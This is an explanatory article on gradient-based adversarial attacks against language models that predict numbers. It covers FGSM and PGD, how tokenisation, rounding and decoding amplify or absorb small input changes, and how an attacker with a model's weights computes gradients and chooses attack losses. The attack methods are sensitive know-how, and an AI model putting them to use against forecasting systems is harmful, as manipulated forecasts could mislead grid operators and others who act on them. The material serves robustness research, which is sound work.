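# Gradient-based adversarial perturbations of large language models that predict numbers

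## Language models as numeric predictors, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next piece of text. Numbers can be written as text, and researchers now use LLMs to forecast time series, predict the positions of vehicles and fill in missing columns of tables. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the model's numeric inputs, chosen to cause a large change in its numeric output. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses this change using the gradient, which gives how fast the output changes as each input changes.

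A grid operator who estimates tomorrow's noon electricity load from the expected temperature and the day of the week is doing regression, which means predicting one number from other numbers. An operator who uses the last 96 hourly readings to predict the next 48 is forecasting, which is regression with the series' own past as the input. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses these window lengths on two years of hourly transformer data. People act on such forecasts. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a work on defending energy forecasts, starts from a tampered meter whose readings bias the forecast, which causes a virtual power plant (a pool of small generators and batteries that trades as one) to make the wrong market decisions.

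### Four designs

In the simplest design, the user writes past readings into a prompt for an unmodified model and reads the forecast from its reply. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. Their method, LLMTime, rescales the series, writes each value as a string of digits with commas between time steps, samples about 20 continuations and takes the median at each step. A plainer prompt in *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) consists of a list of normalised values, a request for the next one and the required answer format. In-context regression works the same way, except that the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs instead of a history.

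Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (its learned parameters), but the input and output are still text. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), the model trains on text descriptions paired with numbers written as text, and the final prediction combines several sampled answers. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) illustrates why the usual language-model loss is poorly suited to this task. If the correct answer is 1.0, a guess of 0.9 is much better than a guess of 0.1, but the loss only measures whether each token, the unit of text the model handles, matches the correct one. One fix is to average the candidate numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

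A developer can also replace text with learned layers at the input, the output or both. *Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) normalises the series and cuts it into patches, which are short runs of consecutive readings. A small learned layer turns each patch into an embedding, the kind of vector a language model uses to represent a token, and a further step re-expresses it as a mixture of the model's own word embeddings. The language model processes the patches, and a final learned layer turns the result into a forecast. Training adjusts the layers at the two ends to minimise squared numerical error and leaves the language model unchanged. The model also receives a text prompt giving the minimum, maximum, median and trend of the input, so it gets information about the readings both numerically and as text. Su and Lease replace only the output end, so the model reads ordinary text and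 a small trained module converts its internal vectors into a number.

Time-series and tabular foundation models borrow the architecture of language models but are not language models themselves. Developers pretrain them on large collections of series or tables, then apply them to new data without refitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes two main ways of feeding in a series. Chronos sorts each scaled value into one of a fixed set of bins, gives each bin a token and runs a standard language-model architecture on the tokens. TimesFM and Moirai embed patches of real numbers directly. For tables, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) encodes each cell numerically and predicts from labelled rows the user supplies.

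These models also lead on plain numeric data. In the GIFT-Eval benchmark results that Chen and Wang recorded in July 2026, Chronos-2 had a loss of 0.485 relative to repeating the last season across 97 forecasting tasks, compared with 0.816 for the best statistical or task-trained neural baseline they list. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on another such forecaster, also says that the best of them now beat tuned task-specific models on public benchmarks. Prior Labs claims that such models also beat gradient-boosted trees, long the default for tables, although tuned conventional neural networks still led on some large and time-ordered tables.

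Papers on these attacks classify predictors loosely. Liu and colleagues count TimeGPT among LLM-based forecasters, although its developers pretrained it from scratch on time series. Strictly, an LLM predictor is a language model that outputs a number or a series of numbers, and a conventional predictor is a model trained directly on numeric inputs for the task, such as a small neural network or a boosted-tree model. TimeGPT is neither, so a successful attack on it is evidence about a transformer trained on time series, but only weak evidence about a chatbot that reads numbers as text.

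### Measuring the error

Write $y_i$ for the true values, $\hat y_i$ for the predictions and $n$ for how many there are. Three measures of error recur.

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

Suppose an hourly forecast misses by 2, 1, 1 and 4 megawatts (MW) over four hours. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 2 MW. The mean squared error (MSE) is 22/4 = 5.5 MW², mostly because of the 4 MW miss. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is about 2.3 MW.

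To express the damage from an attack, take the error before the perturbation (the clean error) and after it (the attacked error):

$$\text{relative error growth}=\frac{\text{attacked error}-\text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}$$

If an attack raises a model's MAE from 2 to 3 MW, the error has grown by 50%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use nearly the same ratio and point out that it penalizes accurate models. A model whose MAE rises from 0.1 to 0.4 MW has an error growth of 300%, but its error under attack is still far lower than the first model's error before the attack. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also plot the absolute error against the size of the attack.

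### Why small changes add up

Take the simplest possible forecaster, a weighted sum of the last four readings:

$$\hat y = 0.6x_1-0.3x_2+0.5x_3+0.2x_4$$

With readings of 50, 48, 52 and 51 MW it predicts 51.8 MW. Now let an attacker alter each reading by at most 1 MW. This limit is the budget, $\varepsilon$. The best use of it is to raise every reading with a positive weight and lower every reading with a negative one, giving 51, 47, 53 and 52. The prediction becomes 53.4 MW. The shift of 1.6 is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and for a linear predictor nothing within the budget does better:

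$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The effect is small with four inputs, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of inputs, even when the budget per input stays fixed. If the forecaster takes 96 readings, with weights of size 0.05 and mixed signs, the same budget of 1 MW per reading moves the forecast by 4.8 MW, roughly a tenth of the load. Random errors of plus or minus 1 MW mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.5 MW ($0.05\times\sqrt{96}$). A fair test of an attack therefore includes a noise control, which applies random noise of the same size as the attack. If the noise does as much damage as the attack, the attacker's choice of direction contributed nothing.

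A forecaster that follows trends subtracts old readings from new ones, so its weights have mixed signs, and this lets an attacker move the forecast by more than the budget. If all the weights were positive and summed to one, the forecast would be an average of past readings, and an attacker could move it by at most the budget.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the matching result for the error. The worst squared error within the budget is exactly

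$$\Big(|y-\hat y|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2$$

because an attacker who knows the true value pushes the prediction further to the side on which it already errs. If the actual load was 50.8 MW, the clean error of 1.0 becomes 2.6. That is a growth of 160% in absolute error and 576% in squared error, from the same attack on the same forecast, so growth figures in MAE and MSE do not compare.

They also construct a case in which accuracy and fragility rise together. Each of $m$ inputs carries a weak signal about the output, and the best predictor gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt m$. As $m$ grows, the predictor's mean squared error, $1/m$, approaches zero, while the sum of its absolute weights, $\sqrt m$, grows without limit. The example slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because the individual inputs get smaller as $m$ rises, so a fixed budget becomes larger relative to them. If the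 budget shrinks in proportion to the inputs, the shift in the prediction stays constant while the clean error still goes to zero.

### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

A neural network has no single set of weights linking input to output. Over a small enough region, however, it behaves almost like a linear function, and the gradient supplies the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear recipe once:

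$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is the loss (usually squared error for a numeric predictor), and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. Each input moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the exact worst case for a linear predictor, but for a nonlinear one, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to how the loss changes over the full step.

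Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which with a per-input budget is simple clipping. A reading of 50 MW with a budget of 1 may wander anywhere between 49 and 51, and if a step takes it to 51.2, the projection puts it back at 51. (The "descent" in the name is historical. An attacker who wants a large error climbs.)

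In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their models were image classifiers, whose inputs vary almost continuously, so the conjecture needs to be tested separately on LLMs that read digits.

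A budget also needs a unit. Liu and colleagues set it at 2% of each dataset's mean. For a load of around 50 MW that is 1 MW, which an operator might attribute to ordinary fluctuation, but for an exchange rate 2% is a large move for a single day. Zhang and colleagues scale the limit to the variance of the input and also limit the share of time steps the attacker may change. The second limit affects how realistic the attack is. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) object in *INTARG* that many attack methods assume an attacker who stores the full history or interferes at every step, which is often impractical against a live feed.

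### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access to every service that runs it unmodified. A query-only attacker, also called a black-box attacker, can only submit inputs and read outputs, and must estimate the gradient from how the outputs change. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, with no access to the training data either. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on their own model, called the surrogate, and uses it against the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that differently built models often fail on the same perturbed inputs, and suggested that this happens because the models are all nearly linear.

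An untargeted attack aims only for a large error, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output. The formulas change sign for a targeted attack because the attacker reduces the distance to the target instead of increasing the distance to the truth. Zhang and colleagues build targets by scaling or flipping the model's own forecast, adding a steady drift to it, or shifting a few chosen hours. A drift of half a megawatt per hour would look harmless at first but leave the operator 24 MW out by the end of a 48-hour forecast. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) measures success by how close the prediction comes to the target, but adds that an attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast.

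### No boundary to cross, and no label

Most of these methods come from image classification, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label, for example from "cat" to "dog". According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the first attacks on forecasters mostly replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with squared error. Regression needs a different definition of success, however. A small input change can leave a classifier's label the same, but *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) notes that any change to a regression model's input should normally be expected to change its output. Regression also has no natural margin, so *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) defines the adversarial example as the allowed input that moves the output furthest.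 Judging whether that movement is too large requires a chosen limit. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) includes one in its formal definition, under which a regressor is robust at an input if no change smaller than $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than a stated $\delta$.

FGSM and PGD are also harder to apply to forecasting because both need the correct answer $y$, which is a future value, such as tomorrow's load, that nobody knows at the time of the attack. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore both replace $y$ with the model's own clean forecast, and the untargeted attacker pushes the prediction away from that forecast.

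The substitute is limited because it doesn't indicate which direction increases the error. In the four-reading example, the attacker can move the forecast 1.6 MW up or down, and both results are equally far from the clean forecast. If the actual load is 50.8 MW, moving the forecast up increases the error from 1.0 to 2.6 MW, while moving it down reduces the error to 0.6 MW. An attacker who chooses the direction at random produces an average error of 1.6 MW. When the clean error is larger than the shift, a random choice doesn't change the average absolute error, though it still raises the average squared error.

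Before the input is perturbed, the prediction equals the clean forecast, so the squared distance between them is zero, and so is its gradient. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged. The attacker has to start from a slightly randomised input or choose a target for the forecast. Liu and colleagues steer the forecast towards random noise with the mean and spread of the input series.

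## How numbers become text and back, and where small changes can grow

When a language model forecasts from a prompt, software first rescales each reading, rounds it and writes it as digits. A tokeniser then splits the digits into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and a parser turns that text back into a number. A small change in a reading can vanish at one of these steps or grow at another.

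### From a reading to a string of digits

LLMTime, which Gruver and colleagues introduced in 2023, first scales the series by dividing every value by a chosen percentile. If that percentile is 53 MW, a load of 51.4 MW becomes 0.9698, which rounds to 0.97. Every value has the same number of decimals, so LLMTime drops the decimal point. The reading enters the prompt as the digits 9 and 7, followed by a comma.

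At this precision, one step in the last digit equals 0.53 MW. Any load between about 51.15 and 51.67 MW produces the same text, so an attacker who raises the reading by 0.2 MW within that range does not change the text. A budget of 1 MW lets the attacker choose among five strings, from 95 to 99.

By contrast, a reading of 52.7 MW becomes 99, and adding 0.1 MW raises the scaled value to 1.00, which the software writes as 100. The text gains a digit and loses both 9s. Gruver and colleagues deliberately put this boundary inside the data by not dividing by the maximum, so that the model would see some values with an extra digit and could forecast values larger than any in the history.

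Scaling also lets an attacker change the text of readings they leave untouched. The percentile is computed from the series itself, so raising the few readings around it from 53 to 53.5 MW changes the divisor for every value. An untouched reading of 51.4 MW then becomes 96 instead of 97. A model that handled scale perfectly would give the same forecast once the software had scaled it back. The change in the text follows from the arithmetic, but how far it would move a real model's forecast is conjecture.

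### From digits to tokens

GPT-3's tokeniser split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and Gruver and colleagues noted that changing a single digit could produce an entirely different split. They put spaces between the digits to force one token per digit. LLaMA's tokeniser already split numbers into single digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse. They could not easily force GPT-4 to use one token per digit, and they list this among the reasons it forecast worse than GPT-3.

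Most current tokenisers split numbers in one of two ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B also use one token per digit, and that OLMo2-7B uses tokens of up to three digits.

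Anthropic's Claude models appear to split numbers into groups of three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports sending numbers of increasing length to Anthropic's token-counting service in September 2026. The token count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on up to the fortieth, which fits groups of three counted from the left. The service returns only estimated counts, so the group boundaries are inferred.

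| Number | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 9 / . / 9 / 9 | 9 / . / 99 |
| 10.01 | 1 / 0 / . / 0 / 1 | 10 / . / 01 |
| 9.19 | 9 / . / 1 / 9 | 9 / . / 19 |

Under both schemes, 9.99 and 10.01 differ by only 0.02 but share no token except the decimal point. The numbers 9.99 and 9.19 are forty times as far apart but differ in only one token. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives a similar example of two prices, $799 and $800, whose written forms share no tokens.

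When digits are grouped from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in the number 1234 and for 12,300 in 12345. Models also differ in where an extra digit adds a token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama-3, which has a single token for each number. A perturbation that exploits the extra token in Qwen may therefore have no special effect on Llama-3.

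### From tokens to vectors

Each token starts as an entry in a list, and the model learns a vector for it, called an embedding, during training. Nothing forces the embeddings of 250 and 251 to be close together. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the embeddings of number tokens to test what they contain. For GPT-2, the probe recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but did no better than chance for 3 and 7. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so part of the embedding groups 250 with 260 and separates it from 251.

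Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numeric distance, on a logarithmic scale, explained 61% of the variation in the ratings by itself. Edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one string into the other, explained 21% by itself, and the two together explained 73%. Every whole number in this range is a single token in these models, so uneven splitting into tokens cannot cause the effect of edit distance.

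The same confusion can lead to wrong choices. Marjieh and colleagues told each model that it needed a compound at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685 and 791. Over thousands of such cases, Llama-3.1-8b chose the tube with the similar-looking number 37% of the time, and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41% of cases. A result from a small open model may therefore not carry over to a strong one.

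Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found larger distortions in 24 embedding models, which turn a whole phrase into one vector for uses such as search. In the two models they examined most closely, the vector for 2.5 metres was more similar to the one for 7.5 metres than to the one for 3 metres. These models don't output numbers, though, so this is only indirect evidence about LLMs that predict numbers.

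Later layers may also correct much of the distortion from the tokeniser and embedding. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits and Olmo3 into groups of three digits, yet *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same qualitative patterns in how the two models compare quantities. None of these experiments perturbs a forecaster's input and measures how its forecast changes. Uneven embeddings could plausibly help an attacker, for instance one who swaps one number token for another, but this still needs to be tested directly.

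### Producing the answer one digit at a time

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, analyse the output side. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole number is the product:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(t_k\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

When a model writes one token per digit, the first token of a three-digit answer narrows it to 100 possible values, the second to 10, and the third to one. *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) extends this scheme from single numbers to structured lists.

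The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct tokens. It ignores how far a wrong token is from the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 500, and two models each give it a probability of 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on 499, and the second puts it on 900. Both have a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, although their expected errors are 0.6 and 240.

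This doesn't necessarily make the predictions inaccurate, because a model can learn from data which digits are close together. Song and Bahri attached a small digit-by-digit decoder to an ordinary neural network and compared it with a standard numeric output. On synthetic functions of five inputs, the rank correlation with the true values was 89.6 for the decoder and 89.1 for the standard output, where 100 is perfect. With 20 inputs, the decoder scored 86.1 and the standard output 86.8. On real tabular data, the decoder did better on most tasks. They caution that their setup was close to ideal, since it used single-digit tokens and blocked any output that was not a valid number.

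The decoder also fitted functions with abrupt jumps that the standard output could not fit. An output stage that can represent a steep function barely limits how fast the prediction changes with the input, so this strength may also help an attacker, though Song and Bahri didn't test that.

Suppose a model must give a three-digit answer. The leading digit is 1 with probability 0.52, which puts the answer near 150, or 9 with probability 0.48, which puts it near 950. A perturbation lowers the first probability to 0.49 and raises the second to 0.51. How much this small change moves the prediction depends on how the software turns the probabilities into one number.

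| Method | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always take the likeliest token) | 150 | 950 | 800 |
| Exact median | 150 | 950 | 800 |
| Median of 20 samples, averaged over many runs | 494 | 578 | 84 |
| Mean | 534 | 558 | 24 |

Moving 0.03 of the probability from 150 to 950 raises the mean by 0.03 × 800 = 24, in proportion to the change in probability. With greedy decoding, the same change moves the output by the full 800. LLMTime takes the median of about 20 samples, which shifts by an amount between these two on average, but a single run still returns 150 or 950 (or 550 in a tie). Even before the attack, about a third of runs would return 950, so an operator who repeated the query would see that the forecast was unstable.

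The large jump requires nearly tied probabilities and candidate answers that are far apart. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30, a shift of 0.03 would leave the greedy answer at 150, although the mean would still move by 24. If the model instead split its probability almost evenly between 199 and 200, the first digit would also be nearly tied, but flipping it would change the answer by only 1 because the later digits depend on the first.

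Gruver and colleagues consider it an advantage that LLM forecasters can represent two separate clusters of answers, because real series sometimes have more than one plausible continuation. The jump in the example follows from arithmetic, but we would need experiments to learn how often a working predictor is close enough to such a tie for a small perturbation to matter.

Using the mean, which is also one of the proposed defences, makes the prediction sensitive to unlikely outliers. Some tokens affect a number's value far more than others, and Song and Bahri warn that a model can give a minuscule probability to an arbitrarily large outlier. If a perturbation moved a 0.1% probability from 150 to 150,000, the mean would rise by about 150, six times the shift in the worked example. Song and Bahri substantially reduced such errors by training the decoder to write its answer several times and taking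 a majority vote on each digit, although too many repetitions made learning harder.

In LLMTime's format, the position of the comma determines a number's scale. The format omits the decimal point, so the digits 9 and 7 followed by a comma mean 0.97, or 51.4 MW. If the model generates a 0 between the 7 and the comma, the parser reads 9.70, or 514 MW.

### Losses and encodings that respect numeric distance

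Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, add a second term to the loss, the Number Token Loss. One version of it measures how far the probability on digit tokens lies from the correct digit:

$$L_{\text{NTL}}=\sum_i p_i\,|v_i-v_y|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of digit token $i$, $v_i$ is its value and $v_y$ is the correct value. If the correct digit is 5, a probability of 0.6 on the digit 4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and the same probability on 9 adds 2.4. In one regression task, Zausinger and colleagues found that a model trained this way matched a model with a dedicated numeric output. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests language models as predictors of household economic behaviour, reports that this training gives better numeric predictions than plain fine-tuning, with about 1% more computation. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*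 (2026) and *DEL* (2026) propose other losses of this type.

These losses act on one token at a time, so they penalize an error of one in the hundreds digit the same as an error of one in the units digit, although the first is a hundred times larger. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) raises this objection and instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model based on the complete decoded number. All these works improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model trained to account for numerical distance should be less likely to split its probability between 150 and 950, which might also make it harder to attack, though this is a guess.

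Another approach gives each number a single token that carries its value. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes BitTokens, in which the vector for a number contains the bits of its standard floating-point representation and a separate output layer predicts the bits of the answer. This avoids splitting numbers unevenly into tokens, but a small change in value can still change many bits at once. In binary, 9.99 begins 1001.111111 and 10.01 begins 1010.000000, so they differ in most of their leading bits, just as they differ in most of their decimal digits. Encodings that vary smoothly with the value, such as the patch embeddings in Time-LLM, have no such jumps at the input.

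### Harmless rewrites that change the prediction

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured how much numeric predictions depend on the way the data is written. They tested harmless rewrites rather than changes chosen to do damage, and used neither a gradient nor a perturbation budget.

They generated their own data, so that no model could have seen it in training. Each target is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise:

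$$Y=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_iX_i+\varepsilon$$

The weights were random values between 0 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the inputs came from either a normal or an exponential distribution. The data had 4,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows. Prompts for in-context regression contained 10, 20 or 500 examples, and GPT-4o-mini was also fine-tuned on all 4,000 training rows. The models used greedy decoding.

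| Mean absolute error, exponential inputs | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | All 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 0.131 (fine-tuned) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.791 | 0.676 | – | – |
| TabPFN | 1.050 | 0.704 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Linear regression | – | – | – | 0.079 |
| Always guessing the training mean | – | – | – | 1.587 |

Linear regression is the ideal method for this task, and its error comes almost entirely from the noise. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini has an error fairly close to that of linear regression. When GPT-4o-mini is given examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, its error is around ten times that of linear regression, and 500 examples work no better than 20.

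Liu, Yang and Adomavicius then rewrote the data in five ways without changing the task. They recorded the percentage change in the MAE, ignoring whether it rose or fell. In the table below, the GPT-4o-mini figures are for normal inputs and the others are for exponential inputs.

| Rewrite | GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, 10 examples | TabPFN, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
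| Rename the variables | 26.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Reorder the variables | 3.5% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Cut 15 decimal digits to 10 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Write the data as JSON | 5.7% | 23.8% | 0.6% | – |
| Reorder the examples | 34.0% | 5.1% | 9.7% | 0.8% |

The largest change in error, 82%, came from renaming "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on when GPT-4o-mini was given ten examples with exponential inputs. The error almost certainly rose, to about 1.59, which is no better than guessing the mean, because an 82% fall would have brought ten-example prompting close to the fine-tuned model. But 82% is the highest of forty figures for this model, all from one synthetic dataset. The same renaming changed Llama-3-8B's error by less than 3%.

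Random variation in the output does not explain these effects. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius ran each setup twice and compared the difference between identical runs with the difference after a rewrite. The rewrite had a significantly larger effect, at the 0.001 level, in all but two settings, both involving the fine-tuned model. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order reduced the error with ten examples but increased it with 500. With ten examples, reordering had raised the MAE from 0.875 to 1.480, and the instruction lowered it to 1.260.

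The cut from 15 digits to 10 is the change most relevant to numeric perturbations. It alters each input by at most 0.00000000005, which would move a linear regression's prediction by less than a billionth. Llama-3-8B's MAE changed by 0.05, tens of millions of times more, which shows that the model responds to the text as well as to the value. A small numeric attack might have a different effect, because rounding shortened almost every number in the prompt, whereas an attacker can alter a few digits without changing the lengths. Some of the effect may also have nothing to do with text, since TabPFN takes numbers directly and its error changed too.

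To look for a cause, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius measured attention in Llama-3-8B, meaning how strongly each part of the prompt influences the tokens of the answer. Examples at the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention than those in the middle, and so did the first and last variables within each example. When they shuffled the variables, the same positions still received more attention. They offer this only as a plausible explanation of why order matters. It does little to explain the 82%, because renaming leaves the order unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's weights are also closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its attention.

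TabPFN's developers designed it to ignore the order of rows and columns. Across 100 simulated datasets, its average changes in error still ranged from 0.2% to 3.0%. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius compare even this to a calculator whose sums depend on the order of the numbers. For someone worried about attacks, the size of the change matters more than whether order has any effect at all, and 3% is small compared with 82%.

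### Where small changes disappear

Rounding can also protect a predictor. If a perturbed reading rounds to the same digits as the original, the prompt is identical and the model computes the same probabilities. Even when the probabilities do change, greedy decoding gives the same answer until another token becomes the most likely.

With many inputs, though, rounding protects less than it seems to. In the LLMTime example, a change from 51.67 to 51.68 MW changes the text from 97 to 98, a step of 0.53 MW. Suppose an attacker can change each of 96 readings by 0.1 MW, and the readings are spread evenly between rounding boundaries. About 18 of them will cross a boundary in the attacker's chosen direction. Each of those moves by 0.53 MW, for a total of about 9.6 MW, the same as moving all 96 by 0.1 MW without rounding. For a predictor that is linear in the rounded values, rounding therefore leaves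 the average effect of the attack unchanged. This may not hold for a real LLM predictor, and a later section describes a rounding test on network data.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, provide the best evidence that number formatting can matter little. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables to classify and rounded the inputs to 1, 4 or 8 decimals. Its accuracy did not change, and they rejected tokenisation as the reason LLMs do badly on tables. Of the nine methods they compared, only the LLM became less accurate as columns were added. With two columns, its predictions agreed 91–92% of the time with simple methods based on numeric distance, so it was clearly using the numbers' values and not just how the digits looked.

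This seems to contradict Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 is a much newer and stronger model than GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3-8B. It also had to output a class label, with no digits to decode, so a modest shift in its internal estimate would often leave the answer the same. Average accuracy can also stay flat while individual predictions change in both directions, and an attacker only needs to change an individual prediction.

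Forecasting results are less reassuring. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* reports that LLMs forecasting from a prompt are sensitive to noise and often do worse than simple models built for the task. The noise was random rather than adversarial, so this result belongs with the noise controls.

Rounding and greedy decoding also complicate the attacker's calculation. The final number stays constant over small ranges of the input and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. To get a useful gradient, an attacker has to use something that varies smoothly, such as the token probabilities or the embeddings.

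## Computing the gradient when the attacker has the model's weights

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient with backpropagation, which developers use to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts from a loss at the model's output and works backwards, calculating how fast the loss changes with each earlier quantity. The table shows where the gradient passes through the steps between a reading and a text forecast, and where it stops.

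| Step | What happens to the gradient |
|---|---|
| Scale the readings | Passes through |
| Round them to a fixed number of digits | Stops |
| Split the text into tokens | Stops |
| Look up each token's vector | Stops at the lookup, but exists for the vector itself |
| Run the transformer layers and compute token probabilities | Passes through |
| Choose a token | Stops |
| Parse the answer into a number | Stops |

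The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the token probabilities with respect to the input token vectors. To use it, they need a loss that depends on the probabilities rather than the chosen token, and a way to turn the gradient for a vector into a change in the digits.

### The claim that gradients are intractable

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attack a language model that predicts vehicle positions from a text prompt. They use a gradient-free search and argue that computing gradients is intractable because the model has too many parameters and its input is discrete tokens.

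Their own experiment contradicts the point about size. Before the attack, they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B for 7,000 iterations on a server with two consumer graphics cards. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA usually adds weights throughout the model's layers, so each iteration still backpropagates from the loss through those layers. Computing the gradient for the token vectors only requires continuing backpropagation a little further, to the model's input. The attacks described below need far fewer than 7,000 passes per prompt.

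The point about tokens is partly right. A prompt can't contain a token halfway between the digits 7 and 8, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the digit. It does have one with respect to the vector that represents the digit, and researchers have used this to attack text models since at least 2017. Wang and Liu add that large vocabularies make the calculation require a lot of computation, but an attacker who alters only numbers has to compare just ten digits at each position. Their best reason is that the attacker they assume can only submit prompts and read answers, and so has no access to the gradients, even though someone with the model's weights could compute them.

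### Three losses for a numeric answer

The simplest loss is the cross-entropy towards a digit string $t^*$ that the attacker chooses. The attacker appends the target digits to the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each digit given the ones before it:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(t^*_k\mid x,\,t^*_1,\dots,t^*_{k-1})$$

Lowering this loss makes the model more likely to write the target, and the attacker does not have to sample an answer. The loss works poorly for untargeted attacks. If the clean forecast is 0.98, an attacker could try to raise the cross-entropy of that string, but this can result in the model answering 0.97, which barely changes the forecast.

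A targeted attack that only partly succeeds can also end up far from its target. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) points out that when the correct value is 0.98, an answer of 1.98 can have a lower cross-entropy than a numerically closer one, because it shares three of the four tokens. An answer of 1.01 is just 0.03 away but shares only the decimal point.

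Another option is the expected value over the digit tokens:

$$E=\sum_j p_j v_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of digit $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* describes dropping all tokens that are not numbers and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. An attacker who does this should also check the model's answers, because the rescaled probabilities don't show whether a perturbation has made the model reply with words.

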